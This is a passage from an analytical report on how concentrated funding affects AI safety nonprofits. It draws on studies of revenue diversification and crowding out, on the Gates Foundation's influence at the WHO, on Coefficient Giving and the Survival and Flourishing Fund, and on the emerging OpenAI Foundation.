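These differences in growth are modest, and the whole statistical model explains only 3% of the variation between charities. The method also required revenue figures from both 1998 and 2003, so any charity that closed in between was excluded. If relying on one source makes a charity more likely either to grow fast or to collapse, a sample of survivors will show mostly the growth.

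Hung and Hager (2019) pooled 40 studies of diversification and financial health. The average effect favoured diversification and was statistically significant, but small. In *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health?*, published in Nonprofit Quarterly, they call the findings "messy and conflicting" and judge the arguments for and against diversification to be about even. The findings conflict partly because some studies defined "financial health" as growth and others as steady revenue, reserves or survival, and a charity can easily do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

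Newer studies have not settled whether diversifying revenue helps charities' finances. Choi, in a University of Georgia dissertation covering 2004 to 2012, found that diversification steadied charities' revenue in normal times but helped less in the recession of 2007 to 2009. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* followed 11,335 American emergency charities from 2003 to 2020 and found that diversification harmed their finances. These charities may be unusual because their income and workload both jump when a disaster happens.

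### Growth, volatility and kinds of income

Relying on one funder can help a charity grow, but it can also put the charity at risk. Suppose a charity needs $1 million a year, and each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. With one funder, the charity has a 10% chance of losing all its income. With ten equal funders who decide independently, the chance of losing half or more is only about 1 in 600. The average loss is $100,000 a year in both cases. However, if each funder's applications and reports take three weeks of staff time, the charity with one funder has 27 more weeks for its other work than the charity with ten.

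Having ten funders protects the charity only if they don't all leave together. Suppose each funder's giving varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 30%. If the ten decide independently, the charity's total income varies by about 9%. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they made their money in the same industry or follow the same adviser, it varies by 22%. Even with a thousand such funders, it would still vary by about 21%.

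A charity funded by ten foundations still has only one broad kind of income. Chikoto and colleagues compare a charity that receives $1, $49 and $50 from three streams with another that receives $25, $25 and $50. If a researcher combines the first two streams, both charities have a Herfindahl concentration index of 5,000. If the streams are counted separately, the indexes are 4,902 and 3,750. When Chikoto and colleagues used the finer count, extra variety within one broad kind of income did not make revenue steadier. Among charities that relied on earned income, the most diversified had revenue about 20% more volatile than the least diversified. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* (Mayer and colleagues, 2014) also finds that the effect of diversification depends on which source replaces which. For instance, replacing some donations with investment income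 adds the most volatile source.

The kind of income a charity receives may matter more for its survival than the number of sources. *Financial Resilience, Income Dependence and Organisational Survival in UK Charities* (Green, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 British charities that had closed by 2015 with 103 of similar size that had not. On average, the closed charities got 60% of their income from grants, and the survivors less than 25%. Charities with more concentrated income appeared more likely to close, but the estimated effect fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included the shares of income from grants and from donations.

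A steady grant may lead a charity to neglect other fundraising, leaving it badly placed when the grant ends. Large charities that closed also had thin reserves, with 85% able to cover no more than six months of lost income.

The sample is small, and Green and colleagues found the closed charities through news reports, which probably favour dramatic collapses. They also counted all grants as one source, whether from government or foundations, so a charity with grants from ten foundations is recorded the same way as a charity with a grant from one. Most groups working on catastrophic risks depend on grants, so the study suggests that they are fragile, but it can't show how much a second or third foundation would help.

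### Large grants and small grants

Studies of research funding mostly examine concentration among recipients, specifically whether a given sum produces more science if a few people get large grants or many people get small ones. A dominant funder also has to choose how widely to spread its grants.

Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments they found favour spreading money more widely. Many of the statistical studies also show that results per dollar level off or decline as grants get larger. But in their summary for Research Professional News, Aagaard and colleagues say the results are not clear-cut and many of the studies have serious weaknesses.

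One of the larger studies, *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016), followed 12,720 researchers in Quebec over 15 years. Those with more funding published more papers, but output rose less with each additional dollar, and the best-funded researchers did not stand out in output or impact. These findings are correlational, and papers and citations are a crude measure, since one paper from an expensive experiment may be worth more than ten from cheap ones.

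Diminishing returns are a greater concern in fields short of experienced people, because grantees can't use a large grant to hire staff who aren't available. A very small grant, however, may not cover a full-time salary or enough computing power to do the work at all. Neither study identifies the best size for an AI safety grant.

There is less evidence on how funders affect what scientists study. Emil Madsen's doctoral thesis, *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt*, includes a study with Aagaard of nearly 20,000 grants from 15 Danish funders. The money went disproportionately to a small group of researchers and to certain topics. Madsen and Aagaard think the causes probably include overlapping priorities and a lack of coordination among the funders. So a country with many funders can still neglect the same topics it would neglect with only one. The study doesn't show whether the neglected topics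 deserved more money or would have led to more original work.

### How much government grants displace gifts

The standard model of public goods predicts that, under certain conditions, public money will displace private gifts dollar for dollar. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) measured the rate of displacement using tax returns from 8,062 American social-service charities between 1985 and 2002.

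A simple comparison of government grants and private gifts is misleading because a hurricane or a charity's good reputation can raise both at once. In Andreoni and Payne's data, an extra $1,000 in grants was associated with $25 more in gifts. To isolate the effect of the grants, they used the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which can affect where federal money goes without directly changing how much donors want to give. With this method, they estimated that an extra $1,000 in grants reduced gifts by $757.

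They then tested whether donors or charities caused the crowding out. A charity that received an extra $1,000 in grants cut its fundraising by $141. Each dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.60, so the cut cost the charity roughly $800 in gifts. Apart from the effect of fundraising, donors gave about $40 more. Almost all the crowding out therefore came from reduced fundraising rather than from donors deciding they were no longer needed. Counting the money saved on fundraising, a $1,000 grant left the charity $384 better off.

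The estimate of $757 is imprecise, with a margin of error from about $180 to $1,340. It falls to $548 without crime and legal charities and rises to $1,262 with environmental ones. The seniority of members of Congress is also a weak predictor of a charity's grants. The finding about fundraising is more robust, since changes in fundraising accounted for at least 72% of the crowding out in every version of the analysis.

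Other studies mostly find much less crowding out. In *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations*, Jiahuan Lu pooled 637 estimates from 60 studies and found almost no correlation between government grants and private donations. This doesn't necessarily contradict Andreoni and Payne, because the simple correlation in their data was also close to zero. Lu finds that results depend partly on whether a study corrects for hidden causes that affect both grants and donations. An earlier paper by Payne alone found no crowding out before this correction and about 50% after it.

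As a remedy, Andreoni and Payne suggest requiring charities to match part of a government grant with new private gifts. A foundation could require the same of its grantees. This would work only if other donors exist and would give if asked, which is plausible for a food bank but less so for a group that studies deceptive AI.

All these studies measure the effect of public money on private giving. Determining whether a funder of last resort leads governments to spend less would require measuring the effect of private money on public spending. The rates of 50% or 75% can't be assumed to apply in that direction, because governments don't set their budgets in response to fundraising appeals.

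### The Gates Foundation and the World Health Organization

The Gates Foundation is the best-documented example of a dominant private donor. It provided 9.5% of the WHO's income from 2010 to 2023, second only to the United States, according to *Who's leading WHO?* (Kennedy and Thakrar, 2025). Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding was much larger, at 72% in 2025.

But the foundation's money has more influence than its share suggests, because the foundation restricts how it is spent. The WHO can spend member states' dues as it likes, but they fall far short of what it needs, according to CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*. It makes up the difference with donations that mostly carry conditions. Lawrence Gostin, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Undark (2025) that the foundation "tends to set the global health agenda" for much of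 the WHO's work, and that some health advocates consider this undemocratic.

Kennedy and Thakrar classified 640 grants, worth $5.5 billion, that the foundation made to the WHO between 2000 and 2024. Polio received $3.2 billion, almost 60%. According to BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*, little went to chronic diseases or to strengthening health systems, which the WHO also considers important.

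Air Quality News' *Are donations distracting the World Health Organization from real priorities?* contrasts the polio money with the 12 cases recorded in 2023. The contrast is unfair, since eradication means getting from a dozen cases to none, and polio could spread again if vaccinations stopped. The WHO's member states had also adopted the goal in 1988, before the foundation existed. Kennedy and Thakrar's figures show what the foundation paid for, but not what the WHO would have done with the same money and no conditions, or whether the foundation would have given it on those terms.

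In an earlier analysis, David McCoy and his colleagues examined $8.95 billion in global health grants that the Gates Foundation awarded between 1998 and 2007. They found that nearly two-thirds went to 20 organisations, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *Research Study Raises Questions About Gates Foundation's Health Grants*. Philip Stevens of the International Policy Network, a think tank, dismissed McCoy as an activist opposed to private involvement in health, but this criticism does not affect the figures. Stuckler, Basu and McKee (2011), in *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships*, add that more than 97% of the money went to infectious diseases and less than 3% to chronic ones. Focusing heavily on infectious diseases was reasonable because they killed many children in poor countries, but 97% left very little for anything else.

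### The malaria "cartel"

The best-known complaint about the Gates Foundation came from inside the WHO. *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (The Pharma Letter, 2008) reports that by early 2008 the foundation had spent about $1.2 billion on malaria research in eight years, or roughly $150 million a year. Annual spending on malaria research had averaged $84 million in the 1990s.

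Arata Kochi, who ran the WHO's malaria programme, wrote in a memo to the agency's head that the Gates Foundation's money was crucial but could have "far-reaching, largely unintended consequences" (quoted in McNeil 2008, *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*, *New York Times*). Kochi argued that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'", with their funding linked to that of others in the group. He said this gave each of them a reason to protect the others' work, which was making it harder for the WHO to get independent reviews. He also objected that the foundation wanted the research it favoured to guide the WHO's recommendations.

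Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, replied that the foundation did not hold its scientists captive and that it encouraged outside review.

Kochi had an interest in the dispute, because he thought the foundation was taking over his agency's role, and his memo was not a study. The direct test would be whether reviewers with Gates funding gave other Gates projects easier treatment, and nobody has shown that they did. Such a test would need reviewers without Gates funding for comparison, and they may have been hard to find. Crosscut's *'The Lancet' critique of the Gates Foundation* (2009) quotes McCoy and his colleagues as saying that "all the key contributors to global health" had some funding arrangement with the foundation, and one grantee in Seattle said more bluntly that "everyone is a client".

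The evidence is clearer that the foundation changed what malaria researchers worked on. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria* reports that the foundation then emphasised a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from passing the disease on. People who received it could still catch malaria, but the mosquitoes that bit them could not infect anyone else. Such a vaccine suits the goal of eradication, but a donor who wanted to save the most lives in the next ten years might have chosen differently. Scientists who agreed with that donor would have had few other funders to apply to.

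The foundation also influences the governments that give aid. *The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries* counts more than $3.5 billion in grants to 310 British organisations between 1997 and 2024. It argues that grants to such groups in Britain, France and Germany help to shape policy and public debate. If these groups persuade governments to spend more on health, the foundation is drawing in public money instead of displacing it. But advocacy grants also make it harder to find experts on the subject who have never taken the donor's money.

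*Navigating uncertainties of death*, a study of a less invasive kind of autopsy that the foundation paid to develop, draws on interviews with people who work with the foundation's money. Many praised the foundation for funding a field that others might have neglected. Others worried about accountability, and one said that the foundation had "much deeper pockets than everybody else put together".

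### Applying the results to a small field

AI safety has a few hundred organisations at most, so statistical methods like those Chikoto and colleagues used would reveal little. Suppose 150 groups rely on one funder and 8% of them close each year, while 150 others have several funders and 5% close. That difference would be important, but chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size in a single year. A study would need about 1,050 groups of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The field doesn't have that many, and if a researcher waited several years for more closures, the field would be very different by then.

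Larger samples would not solve the problem of shared shocks. In a study of 100,000 charities, a funder's departure hurts a few of them and leaves the rest as a comparison group. If Coefficient Giving withdrew from AI safety, most independent groups would struggle financially in the same year, and those that had not relied on it would face many more competitors for the remaining money. Choi's recession result, the closest parallel, suggests that having several funders would help least in that situation.

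The finding about fundraising probably carries over better, because it depends on how managers behave and not on the size of the field. The director of a small research group with a three-year grant has good reason to spend time on research instead of courting other donors. If most grantees do this, the field will seem to have no other possible donors when hardly anyone has asked them. The main difference is the return on fundraising. American social-service charities could raise over $5 for each dollar they spent on it, but nobody has measured the return for an AI safety group.

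The Gates Foundation's record in global health illustrates the danger of a donor's influence more than the danger of losing a donor, since the WHO also receives dues from its member states. Most AI safety nonprofits have no comparable income. A donor's mistakes are also easier to detect in global health, because health ministries count deaths and malaria cases every year and trials show when a vaccine fails. A funder that backs the wrong approach to preventing an AI catastrophe may not find out until it is too late to change course.

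## What grantees, grantmakers and critics report

The results of AI safety grants take years to appear, so outsiders learn about a funder's mistakes mainly from the people involved. Nearly all of them have something at stake. Grantmakers are trying to recruit staff and donors, grantees will need another grant, and rejected applicants have a motive to believe the funder was wrong.

### Open Philanthropy's admissions

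In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) explains why Open Philanthropy was slow to expand its technical AI safety grants. It had trouble hiring senior people, and a search for an outside expert to run the technical grants failed. It was also disappointed with the research it had already funded, and was slow to see that better AI models let scientists test on real systems what they had previously argued about in theory. Berger adds that Open Philanthropy recognised the importance of information security, such as protecting AI models from theft, early on, but nobody on the staff had been clearly responsible for it.

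This account deserves some trust, because a chief executive gains little by listing his organisation's failures. But having spent too little was a more convenient failure to admit than having backed the wrong people. Open Philanthropy was then inviting proposals for at least $40 million of technical research, and past underspending was a reason to spend more.

The disappointment matters more than the hiring trouble. When a funder loses faith in a line of research, scientists can normally turn to another who still believes in it. AI safety had few other funders with much money, so one organisation's doubts probably slowed the whole field. When Coefficient Giving (then still Open Philanthropy) appealed for more funders in 2025, one reason it gave was that so much of the money came from itself. It argued that other funders could correct its blind spots and make bets that it would not.

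### Why some grants are two to five times as good

In the same appeal, Open Philanthropy claimed that its offers to other donors were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants, the weakest that Good Ventures still makes. If Good Ventures were free to fund anything, this ratio should be close to one, because it would move money from its weakest grants to the better ones until the returns were equal. A ratio of two to five means that something other than a lack of money is stopping Good Ventures from moving it.

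Coefficient Giving describes two obstacles. Good Ventures declines to fund some kinds of work, possibly including that of some conservative groups that could influence AI policy. Many grantees also limit any one donor's share of their budget, partly because a policy group's backers affect who will listen to it. A group working on European policy, for example, benefits from having European funders.

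The second obstacle can produce a high ratio by itself. Suppose a group caps Good Ventures' share of its budget at half, and each dollar the group spends does *k* times as much good as a marginal dollar from Good Ventures. An outside donor's dollar adds *k* directly and lets the group accept another dollar from Good Ventures. That second dollar adds *k* − 1, because it would otherwise have gone to a marginal grant. The outside donor's total effect is therefore 2*k* − 1, a ratio of two when *k* is only 1.5 and five when *k* is 3.

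So the claim could be true even if no group in the field were five times as good as another. It also gives little information about the size of the gaps, which might total $5 million or $500 million. And it comes from an advertisement to people who might give at least $250,000 a year.

Benjamin Todd, who judged applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, made a similar estimate. He thought groups that Good Ventures would not fund could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. In his fund's round, these groups had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high. His agreement is useful, but he is hardly an outsider. He was also urging donors to give, and he co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Open Philanthropy has long supported.

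Both estimates concern gaps that experienced grantmakers already know about. Neither would include a blind spot, because advisers cannot recommend a grant if they don't see its value.

### Money waiting for staff

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote that a shortage of grantmakers was holding up funding for AI safety. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If a post stayed empty, he wrote, that money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving often hired fewer people than it had planned, and it had just extended an application deadline because too few people had applied.

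Coefficient Giving's grantmaking had also come to take more time per dollar. As well as judging applications, its staff now decide what the field lacks, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies, and then look for somebody to start it. Coefficient Giving had closed an open call for proposals to make time for this.

The blogger Scott Alexander named five groups that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade Research, Apollo Research, METR, MATS and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has temporary judges investigate such groups for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to them. Alexander argued that if this is easy to do well, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if it is hard, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

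The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names Alexander as one of those judges. That round recommended a total of about $2.2 million for the same five groups, so he was partly defending his own work. Muehlhauser was writing a job advertisement.

Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving likes might still be short of money:

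- The group wants other funders, and their money is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but less than other grants would do.
- It has only recently become able to spend more, and Coefficient Giving can't recheck every grantee every few months.
- Its request is waiting for somebody to investigate it.

Only the last two are shortages of staff. Funder concentration causes the first, and the second is a judgement about quality that more grantmakers would not change. Muehlhauser did not say how often each applies, so it is unclear how much of the shortage extra staff would fix. He also said he knew things about some of the fund's other recipients that made him doubt them, and one reader suggested that he share this information with the fund.

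Coefficient Giving's staff have had more to do. Their number grew from nearly 150 at the end of 2024 to about 180 by July 2026, according to Asterisk. Over roughly the same period, annual giving is set to double, from about $1 billion in 2025 to the $2 billion that Smith (2026) expects for 2026 in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Giving per employee would rise from about $7 million to $11 million.

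But in August, three months after Muehlhauser's appeal, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety. It can hardly have hired and trained enough people in that time to explain the increase, so its simpler approval process probably helped more.

Alexander also complained about the general plea for applicants. A colleague of Muehlhauser's had said that grantmakers needed perhaps six years of work experience, and if so, Alexander argued, the plea would waste thousands of people's time. Muehlhauser disagreed and listed four people his team had hired around the end of their studies. Another reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Hiring from a few universities is common, but it is poorly suited to finding what the existing staff have missed.

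### Pressure to agree with the funder

No survey appears to have asked AI safety grantees whether they have changed their research, or kept quiet, to please a funder. The individual accounts are weak evidence. One online commenter had heard a few people, whom they did not name, complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to campaign for AI safety laws because such laws might hurt the AI company Anthropic. Another accused Open Philanthropy of breaking its promises to an applicant, then apologised after learning that they had the order of events wrong.

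In late 2024 Muehlhauser responded to this kind of suspicion by saying that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk. He added that its grantees regularly criticised the leading AI companies, and that he wished they did so more often. A colleague then collected examples.

These examples are a fairly good answer to the complaint about Anthropic, though Open Philanthropy's staff selected them. They do not show that a grantee can safely criticise the person whose money it is spending. A critic in the same exchange, who had talked at length with Open Philanthropy's staff, believed that a group could lose its grant for publicly criticising Moskovitz or Good Ventures, and that criticising Open Philanthropy was much less risky. The critic called this a best guess and gave no example.

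The lack of complaints is hard to interpret, because both contented and frightened grantees would stay quiet. Arata Kochi could attack the Gates Foundation's influence on malaria research because he held a senior post at the WHO, which had other funders. Fewer people in AI safety have that kind of independence. An anonymous survey could do much to show whether grantees are contented or afraid, if the researchers took no money from the funders in question and surveyed rejected applicants as well as grantees.

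Some AI scientists suspect that a funder's outlook has affected research. AI Impacts, which received part of its money from Open Philanthropy, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the technology's future, including its dangers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers worry the results were biased towards alarm. Partial funding does not show that anyone adjusted a question or an answer. But a funder worried about AI is likely to support researchers who already share that worry, so the published work can lean one way without anyone changing their mind.

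The evidence is firmer that one donor's preferences left work without its usual source of money. Muehlhauser confirmed in 2024 that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy, though he said the boundaries were fuzzy and might move. He denied that this left good projects unfunded. He said other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for such work, and that his team had found few good proposals in years of looking.

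The critic replied that the funder's known preferences had put off people who could do this work, and that they had never met its grantmakers. A shortage of proposals fits both accounts, since few conservatives may have wanted to work on catastrophic risks from AI, or few may have thought it worth applying.

### Caps, matches and other people's judgement

Limiting one donor's share of a budget makes a group more independent, but the whole field could not have done this in 2025 without losing much of its funding. By Manifund's figures, funders other than Coefficient Giving gave $157 million that year. If every grantee had limited Coefficient Giving's share to half, it could have given at most $157 million, which is $252 million less than it did. In 2026 the other funders expect to give $852 million, so the same limit would still prevent Coefficient Giving from giving about $150 million of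 its expected $1 billion. Until there are more donors, a cap makes most sense for policy groups and watchdogs, whose credibility depends on who funds them.

Matching grants address the same problem by rewarding grantees for finding other donors. Open Philanthropy occasionally offered to match outside gifts one for one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund went further in 2025, with matches that could range from 50 cents to about $3 for each outside dollar and higher evaluations for applicants who agreed to take some of their funding this way. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that matching pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended, or 28%.

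A matching pledge diversifies a group's income only if the matched money comes from new donors. The $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI in 2025 included $719,000 in matching pledges, and FAR.AI may already have been getting up to 95% of its announced funding from Open Philanthropy. If an Open Philanthropy grant could qualify for the match, FAR.AI could collect the full $719,000 without finding any new donors.

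Open Philanthropy also advised other donors. In late 2024 the critic who had argued with Muehlhauser estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, which Muehlhauser said was untrue. Berger later put other donors' share of the money it raised or directed in 2024 at about 15%, three times what the critic's estimate implied. The critic had counted differently, spreading the $104 million raised for the Lead Exposure Action Fund over the four years it was meant to last and giving Open Philanthropy only part of the credit. Advising more donors does not necessarily increase the number of people who decide where the money goes.

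Regranting, in which a donor gives money to other grantmakers to distribute, changes who chooses the grantees. In 2022 Open Philanthropy ran a $150 million competition for funders working outside its own programme areas. The largest winner was Development Innovation Ventures, a part of the American aid agency USAID that tests and expands cost-effective programmes in poor countries. Berger writes that the turmoil at USAID in early 2025 halted Development Innovation Ventures' work. Open Philanthropy had found a grantmaker with a different outlook and an exceptional record, but the grant depended on the survival of a government agency.

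### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses several judges, whom it calls recommenders, and a computer program that combines their opinions without requiring them to agree. It works as follows:

1. An application also counts as a request for a speculation grant, a quick payment approved by one of a group of trusted people. Winning one guarantees that the judges will consider the application. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.
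2. The fund and Tallinn choose the judges. There were twelve in 2024 and again in 2025: six on a main track, three looking for work that spreads AI's benefits fairly, and three looking for work that protects freedom.
3. For each application, a judge enters the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them.
4. The judges meet, mostly to discuss the cases where they disagree, and revise their numbers.
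5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the judges, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
6. The program hands out the budget in simulated slices of $1,000. Each slice goes to the judge whom Tallinn values most at that point, and from there to the application that this judge values most. The program then lowers both values along their curves and repeats the process until the money runs out.
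7. Tallinn can adjust the results, and he remains free to make other grants.

Suppose three judges have equal shares of $30,000, and two projects could each use the whole sum without diminishing returns. One judge scores project A at 9 and the other two score it at 0, while all three score project B at 4. A committee that averaged the scores would give everything to B, which averages 4 to A's 3. Under the fund's method, the first judge gives $10,000 to A and the other two give $20,000 to B. An unusual project can therefore get funding with only one judge's support, whereas at a single large grantmaker it may have to convince everyone involved.

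In an apparent example from 2025, the three freedom judges recommended $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. The main track recommended $46,000 and the fairness track nothing. The fund's simulated judge, which represents the average of everyone's opinions, also gave MIRI nothing. A judge who recommends nothing may not disapprove, since judges have less reason to fund something that another judge has already funded.

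Tallinn's own preferences still matter under this process. The freedom judges were expected to direct between $2 million and $4 million in 2025 but ended up with $14 million, or 41% of the total, up from 17% the year before. Tallinn also supplies the money, so a group that relies on the fund still depends on one donor.

The judges may think alike. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has served as a judge several times, described an earlier round that distributed $9.6 million. He reported that most of his fellow judges reasoned like effective altruists and that most of the money went to groups openly connected with that movement. Mowshowitz disagrees with much of effective altruism, which may have made him quick to notice this, but he also praised the other judges' honesty and effort. Two of the main-track judges in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. Under the rules Mowshowitz described,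 judges cannot fund a group in which they have an interest, and MIRI's money came almost entirely from another track. But in a field this small, a panel of experts will usually include people who run organizations applying for money.

Mowshowitz also found that the software rewarded groups for asking for too much. By default, it assumed that the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the amount the group says it can use. If a group says it can use $200,000, its 150,000th dollar counts for 25% as much as its first, but if it says $400,000, the same dollar counts for 62.5%. Judges could change the shape of the curve, but he thought they had not corrected for this enough.

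The main drawback for grantees is unpredictable income. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group, fell from $1.08 million in 2024 to $565,000 in 2025, although the fund's total rose by 80%. MIRI's went from $54,000 to $1.6 million, most of it conditional on matching gifts. Some of the judges change each year, so an applicant rejected one year may be funded the next, and vice versa. The fund gives no feedback to rejected applicants and generally does not track how grantees use the money. It draws on more opinions than a conventional foundation would when choosing grants, but it has less opportunity to learn whether those choices were right.

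### Reich and Berger on private power

Even a wise process leaves open whether private donors should have so much influence. Rob Reich defines large-scale philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". On that basis, he argues that such power deserves scrutiny instead of gratitude, and that donors should test ideas and then seek public approval. Their power becomes legitimate, in his view, when the public or its legislature adopts what they have tested. He wants rules that would make rich donors serve democracy in this way.

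In Asterisk's discussion, Berger drew on his own approach to giving, which started with asking what he owed to other people. He sees a billionaire's gift as a larger version of an ordinary person's attempt to do good according to their own values. He thinks requiring public justification for such gifts leaves too little room for individual freedom.

Reich accepted that donors are expressing their values, but he didn't think this entitled them to tax breaks and little accountability. He described Bill Gates watching a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and deciding to try the curriculum in America. Reich said he also has ideas about schools when he exercises, but he doesn't have Gates's money.

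Berger had already conceded part of this. He thinks the American tax system favours rich donors, who can give away shares that have risen in value without paying capital gains tax, while people who do not itemise their deductions get no tax benefit for their gifts. The public therefore pays for more of a billionaire's giving than of a small donor's, which makes it harder to treat the two as differing only in scale.

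His stronger argument concerns groups that both voters and markets neglect. His examples were poor families abroad who would benefit from a malaria vaccine, farm animals, and the future residents of unbuilt housing, who can't vote in the city that refuses to build it. No improvement in American democracy would give them a say. Reich replied that lasting solutions in poor countries need a working government there, so foreign philanthropy is a worthwhile second best. He also admitted that his theory, which assumes a democratic state, does not transfer easily to global giving.

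Reich was on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy separated from it, and he recommended Coefficient Giving to new donors. Berger was defending his own job to an audience that included possible donors, in a magazine that Coefficient Giving helps to fund.

Berger's argument from neglect seems weaker for AI safety than for malaria. Future generations cannot vote, but an AI catastrophe would also kill voters, who can ask their representatives for protection. Smith reports that in September 2026 Berger justified philanthropy for AI safety differently, arguing that government will not move as fast as the technology and that companies should not necessarily regulate themselves. Berger also thinks regulators could later hire the experts donors have trained. This is close to Reich's view, since the donor is preparing something for the state to take over.

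Berger and Reich still disagree about what should happen if the public says no. Berger told Smith that philanthropy is right for causes that have a strong ethical case but may never win majority support. On that view, a donor whose proposal loses a vote can keep funding it. Reich sees the donor as a petitioner, who presumably has to accept a refusal at some point, but Reich did not say after how many attempts.

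His objection also applies more to some AI safety grants than to others. He warned that donors become more dangerous to democracy as they try to influence public policy directly. A grant for research on monitoring AI systems gives the donor little power over anybody, while a grant to a group that drafts laws gives the donor more, even if the laws are good.

### Attacks on the funder's role in policy

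Critics of Coefficient Giving's influence on AI policy accuse it of opposite faults. People in the AI industry who think safety fears are exaggerated have attacked it, partly because of its links to effective altruism. They have a commercial interest in avoiding regulation, though some no doubt believe what they say.

Others object to Open Philanthropy's ties to government. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. The critics Politico quoted feared that these fellows would direct attention towards speculative disasters and away from harms that AI was already causing.

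Muehlhauser responded to this sort of criticism in 2024 that his colleagues spent almost no time promoting particular policies. He said they paid many people to develop and debate ideas, and these people often advocated opposite things. He cited Horizon's fellows as an example of grantees who regularly worked with Republicans, but acknowledged that most people in AI policy, whether or not he funded them, were personally left of centre.

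This is a fair reply to the charge that funders dictate policy, but it is less convincing as a denial that they influence it, because funders affect which arguments legislators hear when they choose who is paid to work on a subject full-time. Grantees may disagree about licensing AI companies and still all believe that catastrophic risk deserves more attention than lost jobs or biased software.

A third group thinks the funder is too friendly to Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in a small newsletter, notes that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. The article found no evidence that his job had influenced any grant, but objected that no mechanism existed to prevent this. Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that the organization was "definitely not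 the Anthropic Foundation" and had less personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI than others did, but his denial cannot replace a published rule about who must stay out of which decisions.

Berger was less sure that his own side had behaved well on legislation. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring AI developers to assess the risks of their models, but the governor vetoed it. By then an organised lobby against AI safety rules had appeared, and it was stronger than Berger had expected. He thought much of the opposition might have been inevitable, given the money involved and the absence of any large public disaster. But he wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped, since the first version of the California bill seemed to have turned some thoughtful people against them.

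## Money from AI companies

Grantees who have struggled to find a second large funder may soon have thousands of possible donors. But almost all of the new money is in shares of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose models AI safety groups are supposed to test and criticise.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since October 2025 it has been a for-profit company under a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about 26% of it and can appoint its board, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson 2026). In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, valued the stake at about $130 billion and said the Foundation would get more shares when the company reached a valuation milestone.

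By the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares were worth another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The total of $167 billion made the Foundation the largest American charity by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation.

The OpenAI Foundation has given away very little of its assets so far. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *New York Times* report, says the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. Almost all of that seems to have been for community groups, since Fortune (2026) reports that the Foundation announced $40.5 million for them in December. In the eight months to December 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants, equal to 0.6% of its assets, and paid out several hundred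 million.

Most of the grants the OpenAI Foundation has publicised in 2026 are not for AI safety. In October it awarded $50 million to 163 nonprofits working on community services, the arts and local journalism, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). Safety comes under a separate programme, AI resilience, which covers biosecurity and the independent testing of AI models. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs it.

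### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

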